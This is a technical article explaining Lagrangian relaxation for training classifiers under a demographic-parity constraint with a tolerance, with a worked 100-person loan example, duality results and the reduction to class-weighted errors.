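# Lagrangian relaxation for training classifiers under a demographic-parity constraint with a tolerance

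## The learning problem and its parity constraint

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept and loan applicants to refuse. People who build one from past records usually look for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, but that rule may accept members of one social group far more often than members of another. One remedy is to search only among rules whose acceptance rates in the two groups differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Lagrangian relaxation, a technique from mathematical optimisation, makes this search easier by replacing the restriction with a fixed penalty per unit of violation. For classifiers, the penalty changes how heavily each kind of mistake counts in each group, and ordinary training software can work with such weights.

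Equal acceptance rates are called demographic parity, or statistical parity. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, call it the most widely used notion of fairness in practice. It is also one of the most criticised, and the criticisms are relevant to how much tolerance the constraint should allow.

### Classifiers and their errors

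Let x stand for the features of a case, meaning whatever the decision-maker knows about it, and let y be the label, 1 or 0, that the classifier has to guess. For a loan, y = 1 might mean that the applicant would repay. A classifier h turns each x into a decision h(x), where 1 means accept and 0 means refuse. Its classification error is the probability of a wrong guess for a random member of the population:

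err(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y).

A wrong acceptance is a false positive and a wrong refusal is a false negative. Plain classification error counts them equally.

Let η(x) be the probability of a positive label given x. Accepting a case is a mistake with probability 1 − η(x), and refusing it is a mistake with probability η(x), so the rule with the lowest error accepts exactly when η(x) is above 1/2. *Classification*, a chapter in the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives this rule. The whole method depends on another fact from the chapter, that the threshold moves when the two kinds of mistake are weighted differently.

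In practice nobody knows η, so a learner uses n labelled past cases and a family H of candidate rules, such as decision trees or linear scores. It picks the rule in H with the lowest error rate on those cases. This is called empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" means expected loss.

A protected group is a set of people whom the law or another standard shields from discrimination, for instance on grounds of race, sex or age. Let a and b be two groups with population shares π_a and π_b. A classifier is attribute-aware if it takes group membership as an input at decision time, and attribute-blind otherwise.

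### A population of 100 people

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, 60 from group a and 40 from group b, so π_a = 0.6 and π_b = 0.4. Each group contains three kinds of applicant, who differ in their chance of repaying. The last column gives the expected number of errors, so some values are not whole numbers.

| Group | People | η | Decision at threshold 1/2 | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
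| a | 18 | 0.9 | accept | 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 |
| a | 18 | 0.6 | accept | 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 |
| a | 24 | 0.2 | refuse | 24 × 0.2 = 4.8 |
| b | 8 | 0.8 | accept | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 |
| b | 12 | 0.4 | refuse | 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 |
| b | 20 | 0.1 | refuse | 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 |

The errors add up to 22.2 among 100 people, so err(h) = 0.222. No rule based on these features has a lower error. A group's acceptance rate is the share of its members that the classifier labels positive. Here it is 36/60 = 0.6 in group a and 8/40 = 0.2 in group b.

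The demographic-parity gap is the difference between the two rates:

D(h) = P(h=1|a) − P(h=1|b) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The gap arose even though the threshold was 1/2 for everyone. Hiding group membership from the classifier does not reliably prevent such a gap either. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call that approach ineffective because other features often reveal group membership.

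A direct constraint on the gap avoids this difficulty. With a tolerance ε ≥ 0, the learning problem becomes

minimise err(h) over h in H, subject to |D(h)| ≤ ε.

At ε = 0 the two rates have to match exactly, and the decision then carries no information about group membership. In the example, any ε of 0.4 or more leaves the unconstrained rule in place. (The four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines compares the rates by their ratio instead of their difference.)

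### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Demographic parity depends only on the decisions made in each group. Hardt and two co-authors proposed two criteria that also depend on the label. Equalised odds requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the share accepted among people with y = 1, and the same false positive rate, which is the share accepted among people with y = 0. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to.

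The threshold rule fails both tests in the example. Group a contains 31.8 expected repayers (18 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.6 + 24 × 0.2), and the rule accepts 27 of them, a true positive rate of 0.85. Group b contains 13.2, and the rule accepts 6.4 of them, a rate of 0.48. The false positive rates are 0.32 for group a and 0.06 for group b.

One might hope to satisfy parity and equalised odds together, but a line of algebra shows what that costs. Call the share of a group with a positive label its base rate: 31.8/60 = 0.53 in group a and 13.2/40 = 0.33 in group b. A group's acceptance rate is its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the remainder. If both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f, the gap is therefore

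D(h) = (t − f)(0.53 − 0.33) = 0.2 (t − f).

Exact parity then forces t = f, so the classifier is equally likely to accept someone who would repay and someone who would not. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes such a solution as fair by both criteria but useless for prediction. A tolerance lets t exceed f only in proportion to ε, and with ε = 0.05, equalised odds would limit t − f to 0.25.

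### The perfect classifier

The same difference in base rates leads to the first standard objection to demographic parity. A classifier that predicted every label correctly, so that h(x) = y, would satisfy equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. Its acceptance rate in each group would equal that group's base rate, so exact parity excludes it whenever base rates differ. Hardt and his co-authors argue that a rule which merely reproduces the true outcomes can hardly count as discriminatory.

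In the example, the perfect classifier has a gap of 0.2, so closing the gap requires deliberate errors. Each wrongful acceptance in group b narrows it by 1/40 and each wrongful refusal in group a by only 1/60, so closing it with the fewest errors takes eight wrongful acceptances in b. Exact parity therefore requires an error rate of at least 0.08, even when every true label is known. With a tolerance ε below 0.2, the minimum error rate is 0.4 × (0.2 − ε), and with a tolerance of 0.2 or more it is zero.

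How much this matters depends on the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists base rates for several datasets common in fairness research. In Adult, a census dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of 0.20, as in the worked population. In NIH, a set of medical images, the base rates are 41% for men and 40% for women, so a tolerance of 0.02 would allow a perfect classifier.

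Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, acknowledge that strict parity usually lowers accuracy but argue that this is intended, since anyone who imposes it assumes that the recorded difference between the groups comes mainly from unfair processes. They also distinguish predicting a label from deciding who receives something, and argue that a fair decision may differ from the label even when the prediction is perfect. For people unwilling to lose much accuracy, they recommend a softer constraint, which in the present notation means a larger ε.

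Another argument for parity is that the gap D(h) does not depend on the label y, so an auditor can calculate it from decisions and group membership alone. Singer and his colleagues adopt parity for this reason, because they work with labels from crowds of annotators, where the true label is generally unavailable. Equalised odds does depend on the labels, and equal error rates mean little if those labels are biased against one group.

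This reply only partly works here, because err(h) is still measured against the same labels. The textbook chapter goes further and suggests that if nobody can agree on an adequate target, it may be right to suspend supervised learning altogether. Minimising error under a parity constraint makes most sense when the labels are a reasonable guide to differences between people within each group but a poor guide to the difference between the groups.

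Some applications fall clearly outside that case. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting physical strength, where requiring parity between men and women could make the model too inaccurate to use. Foulds and Pan would not defend parity there, since their own guidelines call it inappropriate where groups differ for legitimate reasons. In the blog post *approaching fairness* (2016), Hardt calls papers that adopt parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed", yet allows that it is not unreasonable for some applications. The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, and mostly about who should have to show that a given difference is legitimate. Foulds and Pan put that burden on the organisation that makes the decisions.

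### Careful selection in one group, a lottery in the other

The second objection is that parity is too weak a requirement. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a decision-maker who deliberately picks unqualified members of a protected group to justify discriminating against the group later. The acceptance rates match, so the constraint is satisfied. A similar result can arise without malice. As Hardt's blog post points out, a firm with little data about a minority may select carefully in the majority but come close to guessing in the minority.

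The worked population shows that parity compares acceptance rates but does not measure how well a classifier selects people within each group. Suppose one classifier accepts the 36 members of group a with η above 1/2 and accepts each member of group b with probability 0.6, which makes it a randomised classifier. Both acceptance rates are 0.6, so D(h) = 0. Of the people accepted, 75% would repay in group a and 33% in group b. A second classifier accepts the same people in group a but selects the 24 best prospects in group b: all 8 with η = 0.8, all 12 with η = 0.4 and 4 of those with η = 0.1. The gap is still zero, but 48% of those accepted in group b would repay, and the total error falls from 0.352 to 0.278.

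Parity alone does not distinguish these two rules, but minimising err(h) rules out the lottery whenever the careful rule is available. That answers much of the objection as it applies to constrained training. However, the careful rule is not available if the data on group b are too thin to tell its members apart. The argument also assumes that the decision-maker wants to minimise error, and Dwork and her colleagues start from scepticism about that.

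Foulds and Pan answer that no single definition can exclude every kind of bad behaviour, that analysts can add constraints when they find a problem, and that most people who impose parity will do so in good faith. This is sensible advice for an honest developer, but it gives an outside auditor little assurance. In this example, even careful selection leaves repayment rates of 75% in one group and 48% in the other. According to the textbook chapter, careless hiring in one group can give that group a poor track record, and parity itself can have a milder version of this effect when base rates differ.

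### From constraint to price

The constrained formulation developed over roughly a decade. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, credit a 2010 paper by Calders and Verwer with demographic parity and with measuring it by the difference in acceptance rates. Dwork and her colleagues then posed fair classification as the problem of minimising the decision-maker's expected loss, subject to the condition that similar people receive similar treatment. They also defined parity "up to bias ε", which for yes-or-no decisions is the condition |D(h)| ≤ ε. Several later methods built fairness constraints into particular types of classifier, often in a weakened form such as zero correlation between decision and group.

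In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) stated the problem for any family of classifiers and solved it with Lagrange multipliers. They compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate, so their slack is on a different scale from ε. Group a's rate minus the overall rate is π_b D(h), and group b's rate minus the overall rate is −π_a D(h). In the worked example, a slack of 0.06 therefore corresponds to ε = 0.1.

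A problem with a single variable is enough to show how a Lagrangian relaxation works. Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 3)² over numbers x no greater than 1. Without the limit the answer would be x = 3; with it, the best choice is x = 1, where the value is 4. The relaxation drops the limit and adds a charge of λ ≥ 0 for each unit by which x exceeds 1, with a matching refund for each unit below. The new task is to minimise

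(x − 3)² + λ(x − 1)

over all x, and calculus gives the answer x = 3 − λ/2. A price of λ = 1 is too low, since it leads to x = 2.5. A price of 6 is too high and pushes x down to 0, further than the limit requires. At λ = 4 the answer is x = 1, the solution of the original problem.

We can also recognise the right multiplier λ without knowing that solution in advance. The minimum of the relaxed objective is 2λ − λ²/4, which equals 1.75, 3 and 4 for λ = 1, 6 and 4. It never exceeds the constrained minimum of 4, because the added term is zero or negative for every x that satisfies the constraint. The best λ is the one that makes this lower bound as large as possible.

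The parity constraint differs from this example in having two sides, since group a may have the higher acceptance rate or the lower one. The condition |D(h)| ≤ ε is shorthand for a pair of inequalities:

D(h) − ε ≤ 0 and −D(h) − ε ≤ 0.

With ε = 0.1, the threshold rule in the worked population breaks the first by 0.3 and satisfies the second with 0.5 to spare.

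## The Lagrangian with one multiplier for each direction of the constraint

Each of the two inequalities gets its own price. Let λ₊ ≥ 0 be the multiplier for D(h) − ε ≤ 0, and λ₋ ≥ 0 the multiplier for −D(h) − ε ≤ 0. The Lagrangian is the error plus the two charges:

L(h, λ₊, λ₋) = err(h) + λ₊(D(h) − ε) + λ₋(−D(h) − ε).

Collecting the terms in D(h) gives

L = err(h) + λD(h) − ε(λ₊ + λ₋), where λ = λ₊ − λ₋.

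The classifier enters only through err(h) + λD(h), so the best classifier depends on the two multipliers only through the signed multiplier λ. A positive λ penalizes acceptances in group a and rewards them in group b, and a negative λ does the reverse. The last term does not involve h, but it affects which multipliers are best.

### How the multipliers enforce the constraint

For a fixed classifier h, the maximum of L over the multipliers is err(h) if |D(h)| ≤ ε and infinity otherwise. If h satisfies both inequalities, both brackets are zero or negative, so L is largest at λ₊ = λ₋ = 0, where it equals err(h). If h breaks one of them, L has no upper limit. For example, with ε = 0.25, the threshold rule in the worked population has a gap of 0.4 and breaks the first inequality by 0.15, so each unit added to λ₊ adds 0.15 to L. Minimising this maximum over classifiers is therefore the same problem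 as minimising the error under the constraint.

In the worked population, meeting the tolerance ε = 0.25 requires shrinking the gap by 0.15. Accepting one more person in group b with η = 0.4 raises the error rate by 0.002 and narrows the gap by 1/40, which is 0.08 of error per unit of gap. Refusing someone in group a with η = 0.6 also raises the error rate by 0.002 but narrows the gap by only 1/60, which is 0.12 per unit. Every other change adds more than 0.12 per unit. The solution is therefore to accept six of the twelve people in group b with η = 0.4. Since their features are identical, the rule accepts each of them with probability 1/2. The expected error rate rises from 0.222 to 0.234.

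An algorithm cannot work with infinite multipliers, so Agarwal and colleagues cap their sum at a number B. The largest value of L is then err(h) plus B times the amount by which |D(h)| exceeds ε, because L is largest when the violated inequality's multiplier is B and the other is zero. If B is too small, a classifier that violates the constraint can achieve a lower value than one that satisfies it. With B = 0.05, the threshold rule's value is 0.222 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.2295, which is less than the 0.234 obtained by satisfying the constraint. Once B is above 0.08, the threshold rule's value is higher than 0.234. A larger B is safer against such violations, but their algorithm then needs more iterations.

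### The dual function as a lower bound

Now reverse the order, so that the multipliers come first and the classifier responds to them. The dual function is the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all classifiers:

g(λ₊, λ₋) = min over h of L(h, λ₊, λ₋).

The dual function g never exceeds the lowest error that the constraint allows, a fact known as weak duality. The proof is the same as in the one-variable example. Let h* be the best classifier that satisfies the constraint, and let λ₊ and λ₋ be any non-negative multipliers. Then g(λ₊, λ₋) ≤ L(h*, λ₊, λ₋), because g is the minimum of L over all classifiers, including h*. Neither penalty term is positive for h*, so L(h*, λ₊, λ₋) ≤ err(h*).

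The table gives the dual function at ε = 0.25 for five pairs.

| λ₊ | λ₋ | λ | Lowest err(h) + λD(h) | ε(λ₊ + λ₋) | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.242 | 0.0125 | 0.2295 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.254 | 0.02 | 0.234 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.258 | 0.03 | 0.228 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.254 | 0.03 | 0.224 |

Up to λ = 0.08, the threshold rule is a best response, so the fourth column is 0.222 + 0.4λ. For larger λ, the best response also accepts all twelve people in group b with η = 0.4, which gives an error of 0.246 and a gap of 0.1. At λ = 0.12, the total is 0.246 + 0.012 = 0.258.

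These bounds are useful even when the optimum is unknown. Suppose training produces a classifier that satisfies the constraint and has an error of 0.240, along with multipliers whose dual value is 0.234. Then no permitted classifier can have an error more than 0.006 lower. Agarwal et al. use a test of this kind to decide when to stop their algorithm.

### Strong duality for randomised classifiers

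The best dual value in the table, 0.234, equals the constrained optimum. This equality is called strong duality, and it holds here because the classifiers may randomise. Write f₁ to f₆ for the probabilities of accepting the six kinds of applicant, in the order of the original table. Then

err = 0.45 − 0.144f₁ − 0.036f₂ + 0.144f₃ − 0.048f₄ + 0.024f₅ + 0.160f₆

D = 0.3f₁ + 0.3f₂ + 0.4f₃ − 0.2f₄ − 0.3f₅ − 0.5f₆.

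Here 0.45 is the error of refusing everyone, and each coefficient in the first line is the change in error from accepting everyone of that kind. Both expressions are linear, and so are the conditions that D lies between −ε and ε and each probability lies between 0 and 1, so the problem is a linear program. Its dual has the same optimal value whenever an optimal solution exists.

Menon and Williamson make this argument in Appendix D for any finite set of possible features. They express the constraint through the error of guessing a person's group from the decision. For demographic parity, they use the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups, and require it to lie between some τ and 1 − τ. This is equivalent to |D(h)| ≤ ε with τ = (1 − ε)/2, so ε = 0.25 corresponds to τ = 0.375. They also require that some classifier satisfy the constraint, which is always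 true under demographic parity because refusing everyone gives a gap of zero.

Without randomisation the equality can fail. A deterministic rule has to treat all twelve people in group b with η = 0.4 alike, so the best it can do at ε = 0.25 is accept all of them, with an error of 0.246. Allowing only deterministic rules does not change the dual function, because a linear expression reaches its minimum at probabilities of 0 or 1. The best lower bound therefore stays at 0.234 and leaves a duality gap of 0.012. (Neural networks trained as single deterministic models can have such gaps too.)

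Other proofs remove the restriction to finite feature sets. Agarwal and his colleagues let the learner draw a classifier at random from any family H, such as decision trees. The Lagrangian is linear in the drawing probabilities and in the multipliers, and with the cap B both range over bounded convex sets, so minimising and maximising in either order gives the same value. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) proves the equality directly from a formula for the best classifier, arguing that the usual theorems do not apply because the set of classifiers is not a linear vector space. This caution seems unnecessary when ε is positive, because the standard theorem holds on a convex set if some classifier satisfies every inequality strictly, as the classifier that refuses everyone does.

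Strong duality means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but a classifier that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier may still not solve the constrained problem. Menon and Williamson warn about this with an extreme case in which predicting the label is the same task as predicting the group. At the best multiplier, the error and the penalty cancel, so every classifier minimises the Lagrangian, including those that violate the constraint.

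A milder version occurs in the worked population. At λ = 0.08, the coefficient of f₅ in err + λD is 0.024 − 0.08 × 0.3 = 0, so any value of f₅ is a best response. Setting f₅ = 0 gives a gap of 0.4, which violates the constraint, while f₅ = 1 satisfies it but raises the error to 0.246. Only f₅ = 1/2 solves the original problem. Singer and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities for such borderline cases always exist, and choose them so that the gap equals the tolerance.

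Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, use the same duality for problems that set lower and upper limits on each group's rate. They conclude that a deterministic threshold rule at the best multipliers is optimal, but this requires that nobody be exactly at the threshold. Suppose the only requirement is an acceptance rate of at least 0.35 in group b. The best multiplier is again 0.08, which puts the twelve people with η = 0.4 exactly at the threshold. Their rule accepts only scores strictly above the threshold, so it rejects all twelve and leaves the rate at 0.2.

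### Why only one multiplier is positive

When ε is above zero, the best pair of multipliers never has two positive members. One proof uses the solution of the constrained problem. Let h* be an optimal randomised classifier and let λ₊ and λ₋ be the best multipliers. By strong duality

err(h*) = g(λ₊, λ₋) ≤ err(h*) + λ₊(D(h*) − ε) + λ₋(−D(h*) − ε) ≤ err(h*).

The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same value, so the penalty terms λ₊(D(h*) − ε) and λ₋(−D(h*) − ε) must both be zero, a condition called complementary slackness. If λ₊ is positive, then D(h*) = ε, and if λ₋ is positive, then D(h*) = −ε. Both multipliers can therefore be positive only if ε is zero.

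Singer and his co-authors give a shorter proof that uses neither h* nor strong duality, so it also covers deterministic classifiers with a duality gap. If both multipliers are positive, lowering each by the same small amount δ leaves their difference λ unchanged, and therefore also the minimum of err(h) + λD(h). The subtracted term ε(λ₊ + λ₋) falls by 2εδ, so the dual value rises by 2εδ and the original pair was not optimal. In the table, lowering both members of (0.10, 0.02) by 0.02 gives (0.08, 0) and raises the dual value from 0.224 to 0.234, a gain of 2 × 0.25 × 0.02.

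With one multiplier equal to zero, the sum λ₊ + λ₋ is simply |λ|. The search over two non-negative numbers becomes a search over one number of either sign:

maximise over λ: [min over h of err(h) + λD(h)] − ε|λ|.

Singer and his colleagues write the same problem as minimising one minus this quantity, which gives the term ε|λ| a plus sign. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* uses several pairs of multipliers and reduces each pair in the same way. For a rate with a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u, the corresponding term in the work of Celis and her colleagues is (u − ℓ)max(0, λ) − uλ, up to scaling. This becomes ε|λ| when ℓ = −ε and u = ε.

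The absolute value has a kink at zero, which explains why a loose tolerance has no effect. In the worked population, increasing λ slightly from zero raises the bracketed minimum at a rate of 0.4, the gap of the threshold rule, while the penalty grows at rate ε. If ε is 0.4 or more, moving away from zero brings no gain, so λ stays at zero and the threshold rule remains optimal. If ε is smaller, the best λ is positive. At ε = 0.25 it is 0.08, so a slight increase in tolerance would reduce the error by 0.08 times that increase.

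The reduction describes the best multipliers, but an algorithm may use many other pairs before it reaches them. For example, the algorithm that Agarwal and his colleagues use starts with equal positive multipliers on all the inequalities.

### Exact parity

Both proofs fail when ε = 0. The two inequalities become D(h) ≤ 0 and −D(h) ≤ 0, and any classifier that satisfies both does so with equality, so complementary slackness no longer rules out two positive multipliers. Lowering both multipliers by the same amount also leaves the Lagrangian unchanged, because the term containing their sum is now zero.

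The signed multiplier still has a best value, which is λ = 0.12 in the worked population, with a dual value of 0.258. But the pairs (0.12, 0), (0.62, 0.5) and (1.12, 1) all give this λ and the same dual value. If the sum of the multipliers is capped, the last pair takes up 2.12 of the cap when 0.12 would be enough. A simple fix is to write exact parity as a single equation, D(h) = 0, with one multiplier that may take either sign.

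### Dropping one of the inequalities

If the direction of the gap is known and the problem is solved exactly, the inequality whose multiplier would be zero can be left out. In the worked example's population, the unconstrained rule favours group a by 0.4, more than the tolerance of 0.25, so λ₊ is positive and the solution of the one-sided problem has D(h) = 0.25. That solution also satisfies the omitted inequality, −D(h) ≤ 0.25.

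If the direction is guessed wrongly, the constraint has no effect. With only −D(h) ≤ 0.25 imposed, the threshold rule passes despite its gap of 0.4. The direction may be hard to guess when the groups have similar acceptance rates, or when the wrong group is ahead in a small sample. Menon and Williamson criticise one-sided measures for a related reason. Reversing every decision turns a gap of D(h) into −D(h), so a rule that strongly favours group b can score very well on a measure that penalises only an advantage for group a. They observe that earlier studies had implicitly assumed that a learned classifier would favour the expected group.

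Training can also overshoot the optimal multiplier. When ε = 0.1, any λ₊ from 0.08 to 0.12 is optimal. If an algorithm raises λ₊ slightly too far, to 0.13, refusing a person in group a with η = 0.6 still adds 0.002 to the error, but it now lowers the penalty term by 0.13/60, or about 0.0022. The best response therefore refuses all eighteen of these people and accepts all twelve people in group b with η = 0.4. The acceptance rates become 0.3 and 0.5, so the gap is −0.2, twice the tolerance in the other direction.

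A one-sided check would accept this classifier because −0.2 is below 0.1. If the algorithm keeps running, it will lower λ₊ again, since the inequality it checks has plenty of slack. If it stops there, it returns a classifier that violates the original constraint. Checking both inequalities reveals the violation, and keeping the second adds almost no overhead when the software stores only the signed multiplier.

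### More than two groups

With several groups, one could constrain the difference between every pair. Ten groups make 45 pairs and hence 90 inequalities. Comparing each group with the whole population needs only 20. Let r_k(h) be the acceptance rate of group k and r(h) the overall rate. The constraint, in the form that Agarwal and his co-authors use, is

r_k(h) − r(h) ≤ ν and r(h) − r_k(h) ≤ ν for every group k,

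where ν is the slack. Two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate may then differ by as much as 2ν. Each group has two multipliers, and for ν > 0 the argument about lowering both applies to each group separately. With λ_k for the signed multiplier of group k, the problem becomes

maximise over all λ_k: [min over h of err(h) + Σ λ_k(r_k(h) − r(h))] − ν Σ |λ_k|.

Strong duality carries over, because the expressions are still linear in the acceptance probabilities and refusing everyone still satisfies every inequality.

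One of these multipliers is redundant when each person belongs to exactly one group. The overall rate is the average of the group rates weighted by population share, so the weighted deviations from it add up to zero. Agarwal and his colleagues use this to search over one number when there are two groups and two numbers when there are three.

For groups a and b, the earlier multiplier is λ = π_b λ_a − π_a λ_b. In the worked population, λ = 0.08 can come from λ_a = 0.2 and λ_b = 0, or from λ_a = 0 and λ_b = −0.133. Both pairs produce the same classifier, but their penalties ν Σ |λ_k| differ. A tolerance of ε = 0.25 corresponds to ν = 0.15, so the penalty is 0.03 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. The second pair therefore gives the higher dual value, 0.254 − 0.02 = 0.234, as before. Its nonzero multiplier is for group b, the smaller group, whose rate is further from the overall rate.

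Celis and her colleagues use a different method for several groups. They require every group's rate to lie in the same fixed window, solve that problem, and repeat with the window shifted in small steps. With a tolerance of 0.25 and steps of 0.01, this means solving 75 problems, and the final gap may exceed the tolerance by one step. The method is more general, since it also covers ratios of rates and measures such as the share of accepted people who have a positive label. For differences in acceptance rates, though, comparing each group with the overall rate requires solving only one problem.

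Groups may also overlap. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, keep one positive and one negative inequality per group and look for the best multipliers together with a randomised classifier. The number of groups changes, though. With five yes-or-no attributes, such as sex or being over 40, treating each attribute separately gives 10 groups and 20 inequalities. Taking every full combination of the five gives 32 groups. Also including combinations of only some attributes gives 243 groups and 486 inequalities.

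Constraining each attribute separately gives the shortest list of inequalities, but also the weakest. Suppose a population consists of equal numbers of white men, white women, black men and black women, and a classifier accepts 80% of white men and black women but 20% of the other two groups. Men and women then both have an acceptance rate of 50%, and so do white and black people, so all the separate inequalities hold even at ν = 0. Yang and her co-authors prove that parity across the full combinations guarantees parity for each attribute, but that the converse does not hold. However, many of those combinations contain few or no people in a typical dataset, so a learner cannot estimate their acceptance rates and therefore cannot control them.

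## Rewriting the Lagrangian as class-weighted errors

For fixed multipliers, training has to minimise err(h) + λD(h), the only part of the Lagrangian that depends on the classifier. The gap between acceptance rates, D(h), is a weighted count of errors plus a constant, so standard software, which minimises a count of errors, needs no separate setting for it.

### From acceptance rates to errors

For a group g, let FP_g be the probability that a random member of the population belongs to g, has the label 0 and is accepted. Let FN_g be the probability that a random member belongs to g, has the label 1 and is refused. Both are shares of the whole population, so

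err(h) = FP_a + FN_a + FP_b + FN_b.

Write p_g for the base rate of group g. The people accepted in the group are those with a positive label, minus the false negatives, plus the false positives:

P(h=1, g) = π_g p_g − FN_g + FP_g.

Dividing by the group's share π_g gives its acceptance rate:

P(h=1|g) = p_g + (FP_g − FN_g)/π_g.

A classifier therefore accepts a larger share of a group than the group's base rate if it makes more false positives than false negatives there. In the worked population, the threshold rule makes 9 false positives and 4.8 false negatives in group a, so the acceptance rate is 0.53 + (0.09 − 0.048)/0.6 = 0.6. In group b, it makes 1.6 false positives and 6.8 false negatives, so the acceptance rate is 0.33 + (0.016 − 0.068)/0.4 = 0.2.

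Subtracting one rate from the other gives the gap:

D(h) = p_a − p_b + (FP_a − FN_a)/π_a − (FP_b − FN_b)/π_b.

Multiplying this by λ, adding the error and collecting terms turns the Lagrangian into

L = (1 + λ/π_a) FP_a + (1 − λ/π_a) FN_a + (1 − λ/π_b) FP_b + (1 + λ/π_b) FN_b + λ(p_a − p_b) − ε(λ₊ + λ₋).

The terms in FP and FN form a class-weighted error, and the remaining terms are the same for every classifier. A positive λ raises the weight on false positives in group a and lowers it in group b, with the opposite effect on false negatives. The weights change more in the smaller group because each decision there has a larger effect on the group's acceptance rate.

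*OmniFair* (2021) describes a system that imposes group constraints on any learning algorithm, and derives the same weights by counting correct predictions instead of errors. For N cases, of which |g| belong to group g, the weights are 1 ± λN/|g|, where N/|g| equals 1/π_g. The sign of λ is reversed because the system maximises accuracy plus λ times the gap.

### The weights at λ = 0.10

In the example population, λ = 0.10 gives λ/π_a = 0.167 and λ/π_b = 0.25. In group a, false positives have weight 1.167 and false negatives have weight 0.833. In group b, false positives have weight 0.75 and false negatives have weight 1.25. The table lists the resulting loss for each decision and kind of applicant.

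| Group | People | η | Weighted errors if accepted | Weighted errors if refused | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 18 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.5 | accept |
| a | 18 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 9.0 | accept |
| a | 24 | 0.2 | 22.4 | 4.0 | refuse |
| b | 8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 | accept |
| b | 12 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | accept |
| b | 20 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 | refuse |

For example, accepting the 18 people with η = 0.9 produces 1.8 expected false positives, which add 1.8 × 1.167 = 2.1 to the weighted error. In effect, the weights move the threshold from 1/2 to 0.583 in group a and to 0.375 in group b, which changes only the decision for the twelve people in group b with η = 0.4.

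The decisions with the lower weighted error total 23.6 weighted errors among 100 people, or 0.236 per person. Adding the constant λ(p_a − p_b) = 0.02 gives 0.256. Direct calculation gives the same value, since this classifier has an error of 0.246 and a gap of 0.1, and 0.246 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.256.

### Where the tolerance enters

Because ε appears only in the constant part of L, it affects the classifier only through the choice of λ. A developer who has trained a classifier at λ = 0.10 can keep it while trying different tolerances. The dual value at this λ still falls from 0.246 at ε = 0.1, where λ is among the best multipliers, to 0.231 at ε = 0.25, where it is too large. *OmniFair* therefore drops the ε term and searches over λ alone.

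Suppose the constraint instead limits the ratio of the two rates, so that group b's acceptance rate must be at least ρ times group a's. The constraint is then ρP(h=1|a) − P(h=1|b) ≤ 0, and the same derivation gives weights of 1 ± λρ/π_a in group a. Changing ρ therefore changes the weights even when λ stays fixed. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, find that, for any number of groups, the tolerance enters the costs under a ratio constraint but not under a difference constraint.

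With demographic parity, the weights are also known before training starts, because group sizes do not depend on the classifier. This is not true of some other fairness measures. For example, the false discovery rate is the share of accepted people whose label is 0, so its denominator is the number of people accepted, and its weights depend on the classifier being trained. *OmniFair* handles such measures approximately, by raising λ in small steps and calculating each set of weights from the previous classifier.

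### Negative weights and flipped labels

If λ is large enough, some of the weights fall below zero. In group b, the false-positive weight 1 − λ/π_b is negative once λ exceeds 0.4. At λ = 0.5 it is −0.25, so accepting someone in group b with the label 0 lowers the objective instead of raising it. Most training software cannot handle a negative weight, but a small change to the data removes it. Since a person is either accepted or refused,

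−0.25 × [accepted] = −0.25 + 0.25 × [refused],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The constant −0.25 does not affect training. What remains is a charge of 0.25 for refusing the person, which is how an example with the label 1 and a weight of 0.25 behaves. The label has flipped from 0 to 1, and the weight has become its absolute value.

At λ = 0.5, every label of 0 in group b changes to 1, so all of the group's training examples have the label 1. An attribute-aware classifier will then accept everyone in the group.

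With a positive tolerance and no restriction on the family of attribute-aware rules, the best λ never reaches this region. If λ is above π_b, the best response accepts everyone in group b, and if λ is above π_a, it refuses everyone in group a. In either case, the gap cannot be positive. But complementary slackness requires a gap of exactly ε whenever the best λ is positive. The best λ is therefore at most the smaller group's share, here 0.4, and by symmetry at least −0.4.

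An algorithm may still need to flip labels while searching for the best multiplier. When the unconstrained classifier violates the tolerance, *OmniFair* next tries λ = 1, which makes the weight 1 − λN/|g| negative for any group smaller than the whole population.

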